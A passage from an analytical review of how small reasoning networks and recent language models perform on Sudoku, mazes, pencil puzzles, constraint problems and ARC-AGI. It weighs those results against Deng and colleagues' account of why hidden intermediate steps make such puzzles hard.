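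Hoover and colleagues also trained the same cost tables the way researchers often train looped networks, by running the solving process and passing corrections back through all its steps. After about five hours, this version solved 48.8% of the test puzzles, with the same puzzles, hidden variables and links between them as before. Learning through a long series of revisions was hard here, even though the rules were easy to learn.

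A hand-set penalty of 1 for each clash between equal digits, and 0 for everything else, was enough for CRAM's search to solve every test puzzle. Hoover and colleagues therefore warn against using Sudoku to judge whether a reasoning method will work on harder problems. High scores on Sudoku-Extreme, including SR2's, may show only that a network has learned one simple rule about pairs of cells and can search for a grid that obeys it.

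CRAM also solved every maze in Maze-Unique, a set in which each maze has exactly one path from start to goal. It learned to fill in dead ends one cell at a time until only the path remained. This method doesn't work on Maze-Hard, because the right path depends on each cell's distance from the goal, which appears in neither the maze nor the answer. CRAM solved nearly all of those mazes only after Hoover and colleagues gave it extra hidden variables suited to the task.

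These distances are latent variables, and HRM and SR2 found them without being given them by hand. Hoover and colleagues say it is still an open problem how a network can learn the right hidden variables without knowing the task in advance. LDT has a similar limit on ARC-AGI, where each puzzle has its own rule. It solved only about 36% of the puzzles, and extra search did not help because it could no longer distinguish good guesses from bad ones.

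## What language models can and cannot solve in 2026

SR2, HRM and the other small networks each learned one kind of puzzle from examples. A general-purpose language model reads the rules and the starting grid as text and has to work out what to do. Deng and colleagues wanted to explain why such models reason unreliably, so the value of their argument depends on which failures still occur.

### Where the 0% on Sudoku-Extreme comes from

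People who build small reasoning networks often report that language models solve no Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. In March 2026, for example, the AI company Pathway (2026) announced that its model had solved 97.4% of a set of extreme Sudokus, against 0% for "leading LLMs". A note to the company's table lists those LLMs as o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7, all released in early 2025, and cites the 2025 paper that introduced HRM as the source.

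Several papers repeat the same 0% scores. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026), which introduced GRAM, takes them as a sign that "pretrained capacity alone does not transfer to constraint-propagation reasoning". *Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* (2026), from September, lists 0% for the same three models. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用* ("Applying the HRM model to Sudoku-Bench"), also reprint the figures but note that they did not rerun the tests.

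In April 2026, Davis and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro 200 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles each, and none of the three solved any. In October they tested the next generation of models on 50 puzzles. GPT-6 Astra solved 68% and GPT-6.1 Sol solved 44%.

With only 50 puzzles, the margin of error on Astra's score is about 13 points either way. Many of the failures were interrupted runs rather than wrong answers. Six of Astra's 16 failures and 11 of Sol's 28 ended in an error from the service running the model, after up to 52 minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 reached its output limit on 14 puzzles.

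The 0% is therefore out of date, and the speed of the change matters for Deng and colleagues' argument. The puzzles had as many hidden steps in October as in April, and those steps depended on one another just as much, so neither hypothesis explains what the newer models had gained. Deng and colleagues could fairly reply that they were explaining why such puzzles are hard, not predicting that models would never solve them. The puzzles were hard for Astra in the sense that it wrote about 28,000 tokens per puzzle, at a cost of $1.42, to do what a conventional program does in about a millisecond.

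Language models now fail more clearly on mazes than on Sudoku. On Maze-Hard, where SR2 scored 93.7%, Astra solved 26% and Sol 12%. Both models wrote far less per maze than per Sudoku, so they may have settled on a path before finding the shortest one. They may also have lost track of positions in the grid, because a language model reads a 30×30 maze as one long string of characters.

### Three hundred pencil puzzles

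*Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested 51 language models on 300 grid puzzles similar to Sudoku, 15 of each of 20 kinds. In Nurikabe, for example, the solver shades cells so that the unshaded ones form islands. Each island contains one number, which gives its size, and the shaded cells must all connect without filling any 2×2 square. In Slitherlink, the solver draws a single loop along the edges of cells, and each number gives how many of its cell's four edges the loop uses.

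A conventional solver confirmed that every puzzle has exactly one solution. The puzzles come from a Japanese online community that considers it bad manners to post solutions, so the models are unlikely to have memorised the solutions.

Waugh used two modes. In the direct mode, the model must give the complete solution as a list of moves in one reply. In the move-checking mode, it can make some moves, have a program check the board, and find out which rule it has broken and where. It can then correct the board or start again. The table shows GPT-5.2's results at each setting for how much it reasons before replying.

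| Reasoning effort | Solved in one reply (300 puzzles) | Solved with move-checking | Puzzles in the move-checking test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0% | 30 |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% | 30 |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% | 30 |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% | 30 |
| Maximum | 27.0% | 56.0% | 84 |

In the direct mode, GPT-5.2 went from solving one of 300 puzzles to solving 81 of the same 300, as the theory of sequential steps predicts. The number of possible solution paths and the links between cells stayed the same.

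The 27.0% may also be too low, because 35% of requests at maximum effort failed before the model replied. These failures always came after one to four hours, and Waugh suspects a server time limit. GPT-5.2 solved about 42% of the puzzles it answered, but it would probably have done worse on the rest, since the failed requests may well have involved harder puzzles.

The two columns of scores come from different sets of puzzles. Approximate Labs' *Pencil Puzzle Benchmark* (2026) tested most models on 30 puzzles in the move-checking mode and the top models on 84. On the same 84 puzzles, GPT-5.2 at maximum effort solved 17 (20.2%) in one reply and 47 (56.0%) with move-checking.

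In March 2026, 49% of the 300 puzzles had still not been solved by any model. Scores seem to have risen a lot since then. A mirror of the benchmark's leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 at 97.6% and GPT-5.5 at 83.3%. These figures equal 82 and 70 out of 84, so they probably come from the move-checking mode. If so, a recent model can solve nearly all of these puzzles when a program points out its errors, but the figures don't show how many it can solve in one reply.

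### What checking moves adds

Sakana AI (2025), which built another puzzle test, Sudoku-Bench, describes a typical failure of models at that time. A model would place digits in a series of steps that each looked consistent, then reach a contradiction near the end. It would then either output an almost correct grid or conclude that the puzzle was faulty.

The dependence claim describes this failure well, since by then a wrong early digit has shaped many later ones. Wolf and colleagues' theory of search predicts that catching such mistakes early would help. Waugh's program catches a repeated digit at once, but it accepts a wrong digit that doesn't yet break a rule.

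However, move-checking also gives the model more time to work. The median attempt took 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221 turns and more than 14 hours. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the extra sequential steps rather than the error messages.

Results from other settings suggest that extended thinking and move-checking are partly interchangeable. Without extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 solved none of the 30 puzzles in one reply but nine with move-checking. With extended thinking, move-checking raised its score only from 24 to 28 of the 84 puzzles. GPT-5.2 without reasoning solved none of its 30 puzzles even with move-checking.

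Waugh ran each test once, with 15 puzzles of each kind, so one extra solution changes the score for a kind by 6.7 percentage points. Some differences between kinds are still too large to be chance. In Norinori, the solver shades pairs of neighbouring cells so that each region contains exactly two shaded cells, and GPT-5.2 solved all 15 puzzles. The best model for Sudoku solved five, and the best for Heyawake, another shading puzzle, solved one.

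Rules that span the whole grid, as in Sudoku but not in Norinori, do not seem to explain this. GPT-5.2 also solved 11 of 15 LITS puzzles, in which the solver places a four-cell shape in every region and all the shapes must connect, so they too have a rule that spans the grid.

### Repetitive solutions are easier

Waugh also looked for a property of the puzzles that would predict which ones models solve. The obvious candidate is the number of moves in the solution. The other is how well the list of moves compresses:

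```
compression ratio = size of the move list after compression / size before
```

Waugh compressed the lists of moves with zlib, a program that shortens files by finding repeated sequences. A solution that shades every other cell along several rows produces a repetitive list, so its file shrinks much more than one whose moves follow no simple pattern.

The number of moves explained only about 9% of the variation in how often models solved a puzzle, and the compression ratio explained about 39%. Waugh's interpretation is that a model can extend a repetitive solution from the part it has already found, whereas an irregular one requires a new decision at each step. (The paper is inconsistent about direction, since it calls solutions with high ratios repetitive although its own formula gives them low ratios.)

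This is a fairly direct test of Deng and colleagues' count of solution paths. Every puzzle in the set has one solution, so if we treat moves as blanks to fill, S · n! becomes n!, where n is the number of moves. Ranking the puzzles by n! gives the same order as ranking them by n, and the logarithm of n! grows almost in proportion to n. If n explains little of the difficulty, n! is unlikely to explain much more. The test's main weakness is that it mixes different kinds of puzzle, and drawing one segment of a loop may not be comparable to shading one cell.

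Karasawa and Ichikawa avoid this weakness by comparing Sudokus with Sudokus. They tested HRM, trained on Sudoku-Extreme, on 100 puzzles handmade by the Japanese publisher Nikoli. These have 55.7 blanks on average and the Sudoku-Extreme puzzles have 55.8, so a typical puzzle in either set has about 56!, or 7 × 10⁷⁴, solution paths. HRM solved 98% of the Nikoli puzzles but 55% of Sudoku-Extreme. The puzzles it solved took an average of 3.3 rounds in the Nikoli set and 5.6 in a sample from Sudoku-Extreme. Karasawa and Ichikawa conclude that the Nikoli puzzles require less search, although people find them demanding.

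The difficult links between steps are those that a simple procedure can't exploit. The row of 100 equal digits has the tightest possible links, but it compresses to almost nothing because they follow a simple pattern. Such a pattern makes a solution shorter to describe and easier to continue. The digits of a finished Sudoku also determine one another completely, but zlib would find few repeated sequences in them. This is close to Finzi and colleagues' idea of time-bounded entropy, with zlib as an observer that has very little computing power.

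The compression ratio is only a rough measure, partly because it also depends on the kind of puzzle. Different kinds use different moves, and a list of long lines compresses differently from a list of single cells. The kind of puzzle alone explained about 24% of the variation, and together with compression and grid size it explained about 62%.

### Old models in new studies

A study published in 2026 may still describe models from early 2025. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models at increasing levels of difficulty on nine tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, River Crossing, Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The models ranged from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was over a year old when the study came out in April, to GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

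GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of all tests and Gemini 3 Pro over 70%, while Kimi K2 Thinking failed to produce a usable answer in nearly half of its tests. The two strongest models did well on River Crossing, where most of the others began failing at fairly low levels. GPT-5 Pro solved logical formulas at every level up to the sixth.

Average success dropped most sharply between the third and fourth levels. A constant error rate can produce a sudden drop. A model with a 0.5% chance of error on every move would finish a five-disk tower 86% of the time but a ten-disk tower less than 1% of the time. Utsho and colleagues argue that a sudden drop suggests reliance on familiar patterns, since a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, but this doesn't follow if a constant error rate can have the same effect.

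In the study by Utsho and colleagues, models did worst on Sudoku. Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved any puzzles, and only at the easiest level. But *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers 21 kinds of puzzle, reports that GPT-5 solved all five normal puzzles and four of the five hard ones in Solo, a computer version of Sudoku. GPT-5 failed all five easy ones, with unusually short replies. Since it could solve harder puzzles, these failures probably had a cause other than poor reasoning. Utsho and colleagues required the answer as a string of 81 characters and counted any badly formatted reply as a failure, which may have lowered the Sudoku scores in their study too.

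The results for other puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* are more regular. In Tents, Light Up, Keen and Dominosa, GPT-5 solved every puzzle at the three lower levels and none at the highest. In Keen, its average reply grew from about 2,300 tokens at the lowest level to 40,000 at the highest. In Mosaic, it wrote about 22,000 tokens for normal puzzles and solved four out of five, but wrote only 9,000 for hard ones and solved none. GPT-5 still sometimes shows the drop in reply length that Apple's researchers had seen in models from early 2025.

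Models have progressed more slowly on Sudoku-Bench than on Sudoku-Extreme, though the published Sudoku-Bench scores also come from older models. The test includes many variants with extra rules, for example about the digits along a coloured line. When Seely (2025) introduced it, the best models solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles without help, and most of the puzzles they solved were 4×4 grids. In March 2026, the newsletter writer Doroshenko reported that GPT-5 had the highest score on the 9×9 puzzles, at 25.7%.

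Karasawa and Ichikawa found even lower scores on the 100 Nikoli puzzles, which use only the ordinary rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved at most 4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 2%. When Sonnet had to place one digit per turn, it placed about five correctly on average before making a mistake or stopping. In most of these tests, however, the models could write no more than 8,192 tokens per reply, and GPT-6 Astra needed more than three times as many for a typical Sudoku-Extreme puzzle. Removing the limit raised Gemini's score only from 0% to 2%, so the limit wasn't the only reason it failed.

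### Letting a program do the search

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the rules or understood them but failed to find a solution. One way to tell these apart is to have the model translate the rules into code and let a conventional program search for the solution.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with and without this help on 329 problems of 39 kinds, including the queens puzzle and various scheduling problems. The model had to give a valid solution or report that none exists. In the runs with code, it could use Python and standard constraint solvers for up to eight rounds. For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of problems each answered correctly and how often it correctly judged whether a solution exists.

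| Model | Right without code | Right with code | Judged solvability correctly without code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 | 79.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 | 56.8 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 | 49.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5 | 70.5 | 72.0 |

Without code, models failed most often at producing a solution that obeyed all the rules. Claude 4.6 Sonnet was right about whether a solution exists 72.0% of the time but right overall only 18.5% of the time. It ran without extended thinking, so it did little searching. With code it solved 70.5% of the problems, so it must have interpreted the rules well enough in most of them. GPT-5.5 had less to gain from code because it could already do more of the search itself.

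Some models also lack the skill to write a solver. DeepSeek V4-Pro hardly improved when it could use code, and its accuracy on an easier set of 266 problems fell from 82.7% to 71.8%. Models often needed several attempts to get their programs working, so some scores fell by as much as 37 points when Pati and colleagues recalculated them as if the models had stopped after four rounds.

Not all of the remaining failures with code were translation errors. Each program could run for at most a minute, and the researchers' own solver took more than ten minutes on the slowest 1% of problems.

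The scores also understate how well the models do on typical problems, because Pati and colleagues kept a problem for the main set only if at least one leading model had failed it. On the easier set, GPT-5.5 got 87.6% right without code.

This experiment supports Deng and colleagues' general view that models have more trouble with the hidden steps than with the rules, but it gives less support to their explanation, which is based on the size of the latent space. On average, the 12 models solved 61.1% of the problems about building graphs with certain properties and 29.0% of the others. The graph problems tend to have many solutions, while the others often have just one. The latent space, as Deng and colleagues count it, grows with the number of solutions, so by their explanation the graph problems should be harder, other things being equal. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as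 the kind of object the model has to produce.

Across 39 kinds of hard problem, the time a conventional solver needed also seems to be a poor guide to language models' accuracy. The correlation between the two was only −0.15, where −1 would mean that problems that took the solver longer were always harder for the models. Models did do worse on the zebra puzzles as the solver's conflicts increased, but those were a single kind of puzzle with a wide range of sizes.

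### Being told more than "wrong"

A conventional solver can also give the model feedback while the model still does the search. *MaxSAT-Based Feedback for Guiding Vision-Language Models in Sudoku* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 read 200 Sudokus from images and could revise its answers. In one version, the feedback covered only whether the model's entries were valid. In another, it came from a MaxSAT solver, a program that looks for an assignment of values that satisfies as many conditions as possible.

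When GPT-5.5 filled in the whole board and then revised it, it solved 45 puzzles with the simpler feedback and 73 with the solver's feedback. When it worked step by step with the simpler feedback, it solved 21.

The claim that steps depend on one another helps explain these results, because the fact that a grid is invalid doesn't show which cells to change together. The better score for whole boards also supports Deng and colleagues' case for drafting a complete answer and then revising it. Even with the solver's feedback, though, GPT-5.5 failed on almost two-thirds of the puzzles. Some of those failures may come from misreading digits in the images, so the scores aren't comparable with those for Sudokus given as text.

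### Training on the steps in between

*Not Too Hard, Not Too Easy* keeps the puzzles the same and changes how the model is trained, whereas the earlier experiments changed what a model could do during a test. Its main tests use Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of puzzles the model solved after each kind of training.

| Training | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard |
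|---|---|---|
| Give the answer directly | 0.5 | 0 |
| Make a single update to the puzzle's state | 0.5 | 0 |
| Make repeated updates, trained only on final answers | 7.2 | 86 |
| Make repeated updates, trained on selected intermediate states | 64.4 | 91.1 |

Repeated updates accounted for almost all of the improvement on mazes, but they helped only a little on Sudoku until the training data also included intermediate states. One possible reason is that the answer to a maze already shows many of the intermediate steps, since each marked cell leads to the next, while a finished Sudoku doesn't show the order in which its digits became known.

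Wies and colleagues found the same effect with parity, and this experiment shows it in a pretrained language model. The result supports Deng and colleagues' view that the missing working matters, and their preference for repeated revision. But the Sudokus had the same hidden steps in every row of the table, so the experiment is not evidence that the *number* of possible hidden steps is the obstacle.

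The experiment also suggests that general training on text contributes little to this skill. After training on intermediate states, Qwen3-1.7B did about as well on Sudoku-Extreme as SR2, which has 500 times fewer parameters and was never trained on text.

### Where language models have overtaken the small networks

On puzzles with unfamiliar rules, however, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra now does much better than SR2. SR2 solved 6.7% of ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the test in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. In November 2026, Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

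The two scores may come from different sets of puzzles. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* notes that HRM and TRM's results come from the public evaluation set, whereas ARC Prize tests large language models on a semi-private one. Deng and colleagues compared SR2 directly with HRM, so they probably used the public set too. But a gap of 89 points is much too wide for the choice of puzzles to explain.

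The comparison is also unfair to SR2 because a network with 3.4 million parameters, trained from scratch, has little general knowledge to draw on. But the comparison does limit what we can conclude from SR2's success on Sudoku. Deng and colleagues' design works well when the hidden variables are the same in every puzzle. In ARC-AGI, the solver has to work out the relevant variables for each task, and a large language model is now far better at this than SR2. Language models were not always good at it. In the table in *Generative Recursive Reasoning*, GPT-5.2 scores 9.7% on its low reasoning setting.

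Deng and colleagues meant their argument to cover mathematics and other long deductions too. Research proofs have far more possible derivations than a 9×9 Sudoku, and their steps also depend closely on one another.

In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about quantum computing. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), the company's research system used a non-public Anthropic model and found the proof on the third day of a run. Scott Aaronson, one of the two researchers the conjecture is named after, wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that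 Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, has certified the proof and that human experts have read and understood it.

A problem can therefore be solvable even when it has a large space of derivations and its steps depend closely on one another. The system had days to search, whereas GPT-5.2's requests on the pencil puzzles failed after a few hours. A checker like Lean also makes the dependencies easier to manage, because it tests each step against the earlier ones and can show where an argument first fails. The certificate confirms that the finished proof is correct, but it doesn't show to what extent checking guided the search, or how many other hard conjectures the same system would fail to prove in three days.
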